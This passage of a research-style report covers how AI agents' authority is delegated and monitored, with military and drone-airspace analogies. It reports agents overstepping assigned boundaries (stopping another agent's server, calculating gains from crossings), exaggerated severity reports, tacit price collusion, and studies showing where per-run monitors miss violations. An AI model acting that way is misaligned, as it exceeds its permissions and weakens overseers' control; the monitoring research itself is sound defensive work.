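Delegated authority can also shrink too far. Tran-Truong and colleagues' monitor blocked no legitimate work under a well-chosen grant, but Xu and colleagues' version blocked up to 54.5 per cent of the required steps that agents attempted, and task completion fell by as much as 36.3 percentage points. This is probably because Tran-Truong and colleagues used fixed templates for a few known workflows, while Xu and colleagues let language models decide what authority to pass on. A supervising agent often cannot foresee which tools its workers will need, and the rule that stops it from granting too much authority does not ensure that it grants enough. A company could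 keep the rule and let a worker ask for a wider grant, as long as the request goes to someone who already holds that authority.

### Who can act alone

A monitor that covers one route to a resource is of little use if the agent has another. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, therefore look at outcomes instead of settings. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder, and worked out which combinations of people and agents could bring about each one. They then measured three things:

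- System authority is the share of the outcomes that the system can bring about at all.
- Authority separation is the smallest number of parties that must act together, averaged over the outcomes the system can bring about.
- Principal authority is the amount held by one party. For each outcome, a party scores 1 if it can act alone, 1/2 if it needs one other party and 1/3 if it needs two. The measure is the average over all 599 outcomes.

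In a bank, for instance, a case handler may be able to pay a client alone. If a reviewer must also approve the payment, system authority stays the same because the bank can still pay, but separation, the number of parties needed to make that payment, rises from 1 to 2.

Chen and colleagues applied the measures to three coding agents. When OpenAI's Codex was set to ask the user for approval, it could achieve 318 outcomes alone and 279 with approval. Separation was (318 × 1 + 279 × 2)/597 = 1.47, and the agent's own authority was (318 + 279/2)/599 = 0.76. With full access it could achieve all 599 alone, so both figures were 1. Full access added only two outcomes and mainly removed the need for the user's approval on the other 279.

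Some restrictions did not reduce what an agent could do. The planning mode of OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, bars its main agent from ordinary file editing, but the agent can still change files through the command line. In planning mode, it could achieve on its own the same 537 outcomes as in building mode. Google's Gemini CLI removes the command line in its planning mode, which cut the number of achievable outcomes from 552 to 76.

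Adding agents did not necessarily add checks either. When Codex created helper agents, each had the same authority as the main agent. Chen and colleagues call this replication, and it creates another party that can act alone and so another possible overlap. A reviewer whose approval is required has the opposite effect. Adding a reviewing model to Gemini's most permissive mode raised separation from 1.01 to 1.99 and left the number of possible outcomes at 552.

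These figures show what is possible, not how often it happens. A careless reviewer also counts as much as a careful one in them, although people approve most requests from coding agents. The researchers may have missed some routes, in which case the agents can do more than the figures suggest, with fewer approvals.

### Violations that no single run reveals

Even a monitor that covers every route may be unable to detect some violations. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that schedules meetings and may tell outsiders when its user is free or busy, but not why. The user might have the same free times in two different runs.

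| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Free slots | 10 and 11 | 10 and 11 |
| Hidden reason for a busy slot | Ordinary meeting | Confidential interview |
| Slot the assistant offers | 10 | 11 |

Both offers are allowed because both slots are free. But if the assistant offers slot 11 only when there is a confidential interview, anyone who knows the pattern can tell from the offer that there is one. Detecting this violation requires comparing a run with the interview to a run without it.

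The violated rule requires any two runs with the same permitted information to lead to the same disclosure. A violation shows up only when two runs are compared, so a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm must approve every run and miss every violation of this rule. A more capable monitor would do no better if it still saw one run at a time.

Pandey and colleagues asked nine language models to judge the steps of such runs one at a time, in 30 trials each. Eight never blocked a step. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked a step in three trials, but it also blocked one in a harmless comparison case. When the models saw both runs together, every model except Llama-4-Maverick detected the violation every time. Llama-4-Maverick detected it in 17 trials.

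The proof covers only rules about what an agent's choices may depend on, which is narrower than the paper's title might suggest. Most of the breaches described so far can be detected from a single run. If the cost-saving agent stops a server assigned to the deployment agent, one log entry and the assignment record are enough to show it. Kanchi's exaggerated severity reports also occur within a single run. The monitor missed them because it did not have the correct severity, and a monitor with that information could catch them.

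Some violations build up over several actions, and a monitor can detect these by keeping a record. Pandey and colleagues tested an agent with a limit on the total calendar information it could share. The agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, although each disclosure was acceptable by itself. With a guard that compared each action with the agent's purpose, there were still 20 violations in 60 runs. A guard that kept a running total prevented every violation and blocked no legitimate runs.

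The result also allows for monitors that raise false alarms. For example, a company could block every offer once the assistant has read a private reason, but this would stop a lot of legitimate scheduling. Comparing runs is also difficult because language models often choose partly at random. Two runs may produce different offers by chance, so the company would need many runs to find a pattern.

Prevention is easier in this example because a separate program can give the assistant only the free and busy times, so the choice of slot cannot depend on the reasons. The problem may not arise with every model. In 80 trials of a similar task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not reveal the hidden reason.

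### How armies narrow the gap

Soldiers with loaded rifles can also do far more than they are authorized to do, and no reference monitor checks their shots. Armies rely on training beforehand and on law and punishment afterwards. Training teaches soldiers to respect a boundary even when crossing it looks useful, and US military law makes disobeying a lawful order an offence whether or not anyone is hurt. Kanchi mostly did not find this respect for the boundary itself in the newer Claude models, which cited harm much more often than the assignment.

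Their refusals suggest that training can make agents more restrained, though Kanchi could not establish the cause. Punishment is harder to apply to agents, because it deters people who expect to be caught and care about the consequences. The older models often calculated what they would gain from a crossing, so a stated penalty might have deterred them too, but the experiments did not include one. A penalty that applied only to detected crossings could also encourage an agent to hide them. The people who assign tasks and set permissions can be held responsible in the ordinary way, which gives them a reason to install a monitor.

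Armies also partly solve the problem of lost limits by using fixed wording. An order such as "weapons hold" goes from headquarters to the missile crews in the same two words, so officers in between have little to rephrase. A company can similarly attach the user's exact limit to every task and have the monitor check actions against the original.

None of these methods is fully reliable. In 2003, for example, V Corps made uncleared attacks in the Third Infantry Division's area. A company can block such an action before it happens, which an army usually cannot do, but a strict monitor also blocks helpful actions that cross a boundary. In a small demonstration, Kanchi's judge blocked an action just because it named another agent's incident, even though the action would have helped that agent. If a company wants an emergency exception, like the one for firing across a unit boundary, it has to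 write the conditions into the monitor's rules and have a person review each use.

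## Agents with no common superior

A company can place a monitor over its own agents, but not over those of its bank, its suppliers or its competitors. When agents belong to different owners, nobody can give orders to all of them, so any rule about who goes first depends on agreement. Military coalitions have the same problem, because governments rarely give a foreign general full authority over their troops.

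### Coalition command

US doctrine describes three ways to command a coalition.

| Arrangement | Who commands | Example | What the members give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | Each country, or group of countries, commands its own forces | The 1991 Gulf War, with separate American-led and Saudi-led commands | A quick way to settle disputes or move forces between commands |
| Lead nation | One country supplies the commander and most of the staff | Australia in East Timor, 1999 | The other members' influence over plans |
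| Integrated | One commander has a staff drawn from all the members | NATO in Kosovo from 1999 | Speed, since members must first agree on common procedures and then on major decisions |

Parallel command works best when the forces can stay apart. In the Gulf War, the two commands had separate sectors, and a centre staffed by American and Saudi officers passed information between them but had no authority to command. Parallel command is weakest at the boundary between the forces. At Leyte Gulf, divided command left a strait unguarded even though both fleets were American.

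Even in an integrated command, the top commander's authority is incomplete. In June 1999 NATO's supreme commander, the American general Wesley Clark, wanted troops to block the runway at Pristina airport to stop Russia from flying in reinforcements. The British general Mike Jackson, who commanded NATO's force in Kosovo, refused. His government backed him, and the runway stayed open.

Governments also set national caveats, which are restrictions on what their troops may do. In Afghanistan, some countries kept their soldiers out of the most dangerous provinces or barred them from offensive operations. A commander has to plan around the caveats he knows about, but one he discovers during a battle creates a coverage gap, because he may be counting on a reserve that isn't allowed to come.

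Coalitions rely on liaison officers to find such problems early. These officers work in another force's headquarters, explain what their own side can and will do, and report back. They have no authority over either force, so they can reveal a conflict but not settle it. They can also help with identification, which matters when the shooter and the target may belong to different countries, as in the 2026 losses over Kuwait.

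Agents from different companies mostly work under something like parallel command. A large retailer might impose its rules on its suppliers' agents, as a lead nation would, but competitors are unlikely to accept one another's orders. Drone delivery companies in the United States have had to find another way to share airspace.

### How rival drone operators share airspace

In July 2024 the FAA (2024) first authorised several companies to fly drones beyond their pilots' sight in the same airspace, near Dallas. The companies manage the traffic themselves under the agency's oversight. They use ASTM's F3548 standard, whose main purpose is strategic deconfliction, or removing conflicts between flight plans before take-off.

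The standard calls a plan an operational intent. It consists of one or more blocks of airspace, each with an outline on the map, a lower and an upper altitude, a start time and an end time. Two plans conflict if any of their blocks overlap in both space and time.

Operators file plans through service suppliers, which may be their own software or another company's. The suppliers find one another through a shared discovery service. For each plan, this service holds only a short reference with the plan's rough location and time, its current version code and the address of the supplier that manages it. The exact route stays with that supplier. InterUSS's *USS to USS Discovery and Synchronization*, which documents an open-source version of the service, describes this as protecting the privacy of operators and their customers.

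To file a plan, a supplier goes through these steps.

1. It asks the discovery service which other plans touch the area during the flight.
2. It contacts the suppliers that manage those plans and obtains the exact blocks and priorities.
3. It checks for overlaps and, if necessary, changes the route or time.
4. It files the plan together with the current version code of every other relevant plan. If a code is missing or out of date, the service refuses the filing. InterUSS tests for this refusal, and for whether the reply lists the plans that the supplier missed.
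5. If the service accepts the plan, it issues a new version code and lists the suppliers that have asked for notices about the area. The filing supplier then sends them the details.

This applies optimistic control to airspace. The version codes prove that a supplier has the latest information about everyone else's claims, which fencing tokens do not.

The discovery service does not check whether the exact routes overlap. A faulty or dishonest supplier could attach all the right codes and still file a plan that conflicts with another, so the system depends on testing the suppliers beforehand. When a drone strays from its planned airspace, however, its supplier can report this without attaching any codes, because other suppliers need a warning even if nobody can remove the conflict.

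A newer set of US rules adds two levels of priority. According to Lamprecht's *SDD v2.0 PRD*, a draft planning document from one participant, suppliers had to support them by 6 March 2026. A high-priority plan may conflict with a low-priority one, but a supplier may not accept or activate a low-priority plan that conflicts with a high-priority one.

### One conflict between two operators

Suppose a grocery company and a pharmacy both deliver in the same suburb. Real version codes have at least 16 characters, but a single letter is enough here.

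| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:40 | The grocer's supplier finds no other plans and files a flight from 14:00 to 14:10. It receives code K |
| 13:50 | The pharmacy's supplier wants to fly from 14:05 to 14:12. It obtains the grocer's plan, finds an overlap above a school and decides to start at 14:11 instead |
| 13:51 | The grocer's supplier extends its flight to 14:15 because of a headwind. Its code changes to M |
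| 13:52 | The pharmacy's supplier files for 14:11 to 14:18 with code K. The service refuses and lists the grocer's plan |
| 13:53 | The pharmacy's supplier obtains the new details and files for 14:16 to 14:23 with code M. The service accepts |

Without the check, both companies would have planned to be above the school between 14:11 and 14:15. The pharmacy's information was only two minutes old. If both suppliers had filed at the same time, the service would have processed one first and refused the other, much as git did with the compiler agents' claims.

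Now suppose the pharmacy's drone is carrying a defibrillator and has high priority. Its supplier can file for the original time of 14:05, despite the overlap, if it attaches code M. The grocer's supplier must then warn the grocer and cannot activate the conflicting plan, so the grocer must wait or change the route. If the grocer's drone were already in the air, its pilot would get a warning but would still decide what to do, because priority only determines which plan stands. ASTM (2022) limits the standard's safety case to strategic deconfliction, so avoiding a collision in flight needs other methods.

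### Results from Dallas and Alaska

Flytrex and Wing's *Flytrex, Wing Implement Commercial Strategic Flight Coordination in Overlapping Airspace* (2025) announced that the two delivery companies had begun using the standard every day near Dallas. Unmanned Airspace's *Results are in from the first US automated UTM service* (2026) gives their figures for January and February 2026. The companies made about 8,000 deliveries in two shared areas and flew at the same time on 30 of 31 active days. They had no conflicts, and nobody at either company had to coordinate flights by hand.

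These are the companies' own figures. Even if every flight was an independent trial, no conflicts in 8,000 flights would be compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 2,700. The result also covers only conflicts between flight plans, which the system is designed to prevent. It does not show how closely the drones followed their plans or how long flights had to wait.

A trial in Alaska in July 2025 provides some evidence on both questions. CNA's *Enabling UTM Airspace Equity Using an Agent-Based Model* (2025) describes how three pilots played a delivery company, a public agency and an emergency service. Each day had 20 planned flights, five of them simulated. The trial used ASTM's data formats, but a central program resolved the conflicts, always by delaying a flight, and higher-priority flights went first.

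On average, 21 per cent of each flight path lay outside the filed airspace, although the standard requires drones to stay inside 95 per cent of the time. The main reason was that the filed blocks appeared on a separate tablet from the flight controls, so the pilots had to copy the boundaries by eye. Pilots at first took more than two minutes on average to acknowledge a changed plan, and later about one minute. One change was not acknowledged until the next day. A procedure that programs complete in milliseconds can still fail if a busy person has to act on the result.

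CNA also compared two ways of choosing between flights of equal priority. Under the usual rule, the first to file goes first. Under a lottery, the program collected each hour's flights and scheduled them in random order shortly before the hour began. In one pair of runs, the lottery cut the average departure delay from 24 to 15 minutes, and in another, the average was 13.8 minutes under both methods. But operators in the lottery waited an average of 36 to 39 minutes for a final schedule, compared with 9 to 12 under the usual rule.

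The pilots still preferred the lottery because changes arrived at predictable times. Under the usual rule, a more urgent flight could displace theirs minutes before take-off. The lottery prevented this by closing each hour's schedule when the hour began, even to emergencies, so a rescue flight filed at five past ten could not leave before eleven. CNA suggests studying a mixed system that would schedule emergencies immediately. The delay figures are rough because each arrangement was run only once, and rain forced one run to be held as a tabletop exercise without aircraft.

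In simulations of 250 flights a day, the lottery reduced cancellations by 84 per cent, though CNA gives contradictory accounts of whether flights were rescheduled more or less often. Priority levels reduced cancellations of high-priority flights by 91 per cent but raised the overall cancellation rate, because most flights had low priority.

### The laser in Texas

On 25 February 2026, the US military used a laser to shoot down a drone near Fort Hancock, Texas, about 50 miles southeast of El Paso. The drone belonged to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the US border agency. US officials confirmed this to Altman and Newdick (2026) for *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small*. *Our heads are exploding* (Funk and Toropin, 2026) dates the incident to 26 February, but *FAA, Pentagon sign agreement on deploying anti-drone laser system near Mexico* (Shepardson, 2026) also gives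 25 February.

The agencies said in a joint statement that the drone had seemed threatening and was inside military airspace. Unnamed sources quoted by Bloomberg (2026) said the military did not know the drone was CBP's and had not coordinated with the FAA before firing.

Two weeks earlier, CBP itself had fired a laser, on loan from the Army, near El Paso without coordinating with the FAA, according to Funk and Toropin's sources. The target was reportedly a party balloon. The FAA responded by closing the city's airspace for several hours. Members of Congress blamed poor coordination in both cases, but Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy did not think a communication problem had caused the El Paso closure.

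Each agency had a legitimate role. The military may stop drones that threaten its bases and missions, but it has no general authority to police domestic airspace. CBP patrols the border, and the FAA is responsible for air traffic safety. All three have a common superior, the president, but no president can check every target. They needed a working procedure for telling one another what was flying before anyone fired.

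In April the FAA (2026) and the military completed a safety assessment and found that the laser posed no undue risk to passenger aircraft. Their agreement also permits its use under conditions approved in advance, according to Small Wars Journal's *Integrating Counter-Drone Systems into the National Airspace* (2026). DroneXL (2026) objects that this does not fix the original problem, that the agencies had not told one another what was in the air. Based on the published terms, the objection seems right, since assessing the risk to airliners does not help a laser crew recognise a CBP drone. The agencies may have changed their procedures privately.

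The question has become more pressing since then. In September, military officials told CBS News that a laser had brought down 11 drones in less than two weeks (*Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*, 2026). In October, three departments coordinated a new flight restriction for drones along the border (Wilkinson, *DOT sets up no-drone zone along southern border*, 2026). A ban on outside drones makes any unidentified drone look more suspicious, so the agencies have even more reason to share their own flight plans.

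A discovery service like the one in Dallas could let a laser crew look up friendly flights. CBP would not want smugglers to see its patrols, but it could give only the other agencies access and release exact routes only on request. The service would still have to cover late changes and drones that stray from their plans.

### Proposals for agents that meet across organisations

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) at Australia's Gradient Institute mapped which controls are available when agents from different organisations interact. They wrote their report for the Australian government, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published a summary, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026). The researchers distinguish three settings by how much governance the agents share.

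| Setting | Who holds the controls | Examples of controls | What one organisation cannot control |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation runs every agent | That organisation | Fixed message formats, a mix of models, saved states to return to | Nothing is out of reach, though the agents may still interact badly |
| Several organisations share an agreement | Each runs its own agents, and all of them maintain the common rules and systems | Entry conditions, dispute procedures, shared monitoring, automatic halts | Other members' incentives, and patterns across all the agents |
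| The open internet | Each organisation limits its own agents, and others run the identity and reputation systems | Narrow permissions, or dealing only with agents that meet the same voluntary standards | False identities, unstable markets, overuse of shared resources |

The Dallas system belongs in the second row. Collusion shows why that setting needs shared monitoring. Suppose two companies' pricing agents each notice that the other matches price rises instead of undercutting them, and both keep raising prices. Neither company asked for this and the agents never exchanged a message, so each company's own logs may show no sign of collusion. Someone has to compare both companies' prices to detect it, and the companies have little reason to do so because they profit from the higher prices.

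On the open internet, one party can also pose as several. In the department's example, a malicious agent registers four identities that vouch for one another and so earns a good reputation. Fake identities would undermine a lottery too. If ten operators want the same slot, each has a 10 per cent chance of being drawn first, but an operator that registers nine extra identities holds 10 of the 19 entries and has a 53 per cent chance. Proposed remedies include limiting each person to one basic credential and tying every agent's identity to its owner.

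An organisation can restrict its own agents today, but this makes them less useful. Alternatively, agents could find others that follow the same standards and agree on rules as they meet, but the registers of identities, reputations and tools this requires hardly exist yet. Reid and colleagues deliberately make no policy recommendations, but they identify gaps that neither individual companies nor voluntary groups can close.

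The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* presents a 2026 memo based on a workshop with the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. The memo calls for standard agent identities and registries, tests of how agents behave with other systems, continuous monitoring with automatic containment, and reporting of incidents before they spread. It also proposes using liability, insurance and purchasing standards to reward good behaviour.

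The last proposal matters most where nobody can give orders, because insurers can still charge a careless company more and customers can still refuse to buy from it. The foundation wants developers, the companies that use agents, evaluators and regulators to work together on all five areas. That could itself create a coverage gap unless each job also has a named owner. Both proposals are untested frameworks, so the drone trials are better evidence of how such arrangements work in practice.

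### Who controls the register

Whoever runs a shared register gains power over everyone who needs it. A single host could charge high fees, study a rival's plans or delay its claims. The designers of the drone system foresaw part of this problem. According to *Discovery and Synchronization Service Architectural Notes* (Rios, 2024), they wanted several organisations to host the service together, partly to avoid having to "pick a winner". Each host runs a synchronised copy, and a supplier gets the same answer from any of them. A host also learns relatively little, because the exact routes are stored elsewhere.

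Under joint hosting, someone still has the power to set the rules. In the US programme a committee considers requests for high priority, according to Lamprecht, and every supplier has to pass new tests when the rules change. If established companies dominated such a body, they could make entry expensive for newcomers without refusing any of them.

Competing registers would give any single host less power, but they would have to stay consistent with one another. Rios compares two linked discovery services to prisoners in separate cells who each keep a chessboard and play by calling out their moves. This can work, but mistakes are easy to make.

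### The incentive to overclaim

In the Alaska trial, operators declared the priority of their own flights. When time ran short, somebody changed a flight to "emergency" so that it could leave at once. If operators can choose any label without penalty, they all have a reason to choose the highest one, and the label soon stops distinguishing urgent flights from the rest.

The US programme makes operators justify high priority to its committee, but approval to use the label does not prove that each later flight is urgent. Lamprecht also notes that partners had asked for a way to track the effects of high-priority flights, which the monthly report form did not yet include. A committee could check a random sample of flights afterwards, or limit each operator's high-priority claims per month. A limit would have to exempt real emergencies, and claims of an emergency would still need checking.

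Operators can also claim too much space or time. The first-come, first-served rule rewards early filing, even for flights that may never happen. Airports have a similar problem with landing slots. Airlines generally keep their slots only if they use at least 80 per cent of them, so some have flown nearly empty aircraft.

A less drastic remedy is for each agent to claim less at a time. CNA split some flights into an outward leg, a task and a return leg, so that each flight reserved only the airspace it needed at the time. In simulations with the usual filing rule, this cut cancellations by an average of 35 per cent. Splitting worked less well in the real flights because the test area was small and the pilots found the segments hard to follow.

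### Agents that never join

A shared procedure binds only those who use it. CNA's software did not cover ordinary aircraft, so the pilots had to watch for them. This problem is easier to handle in software when the disputed resource has an owner who can refuse access to anyone who doesn't use the procedure.

Suppose a company's deployment agent plans to update the payment page at two o'clock, while its bank's agent plans to replace the security keys for the page's connection to the bank. Both could file their plans in a shared register. The bank's system could then refuse any change to the connection unless the request carried the current version codes, whether or not the requesting agent used the register. Nobody can impose a similar check on changes to a market price or a public website's reputation, so outsiders can affect both without permission.
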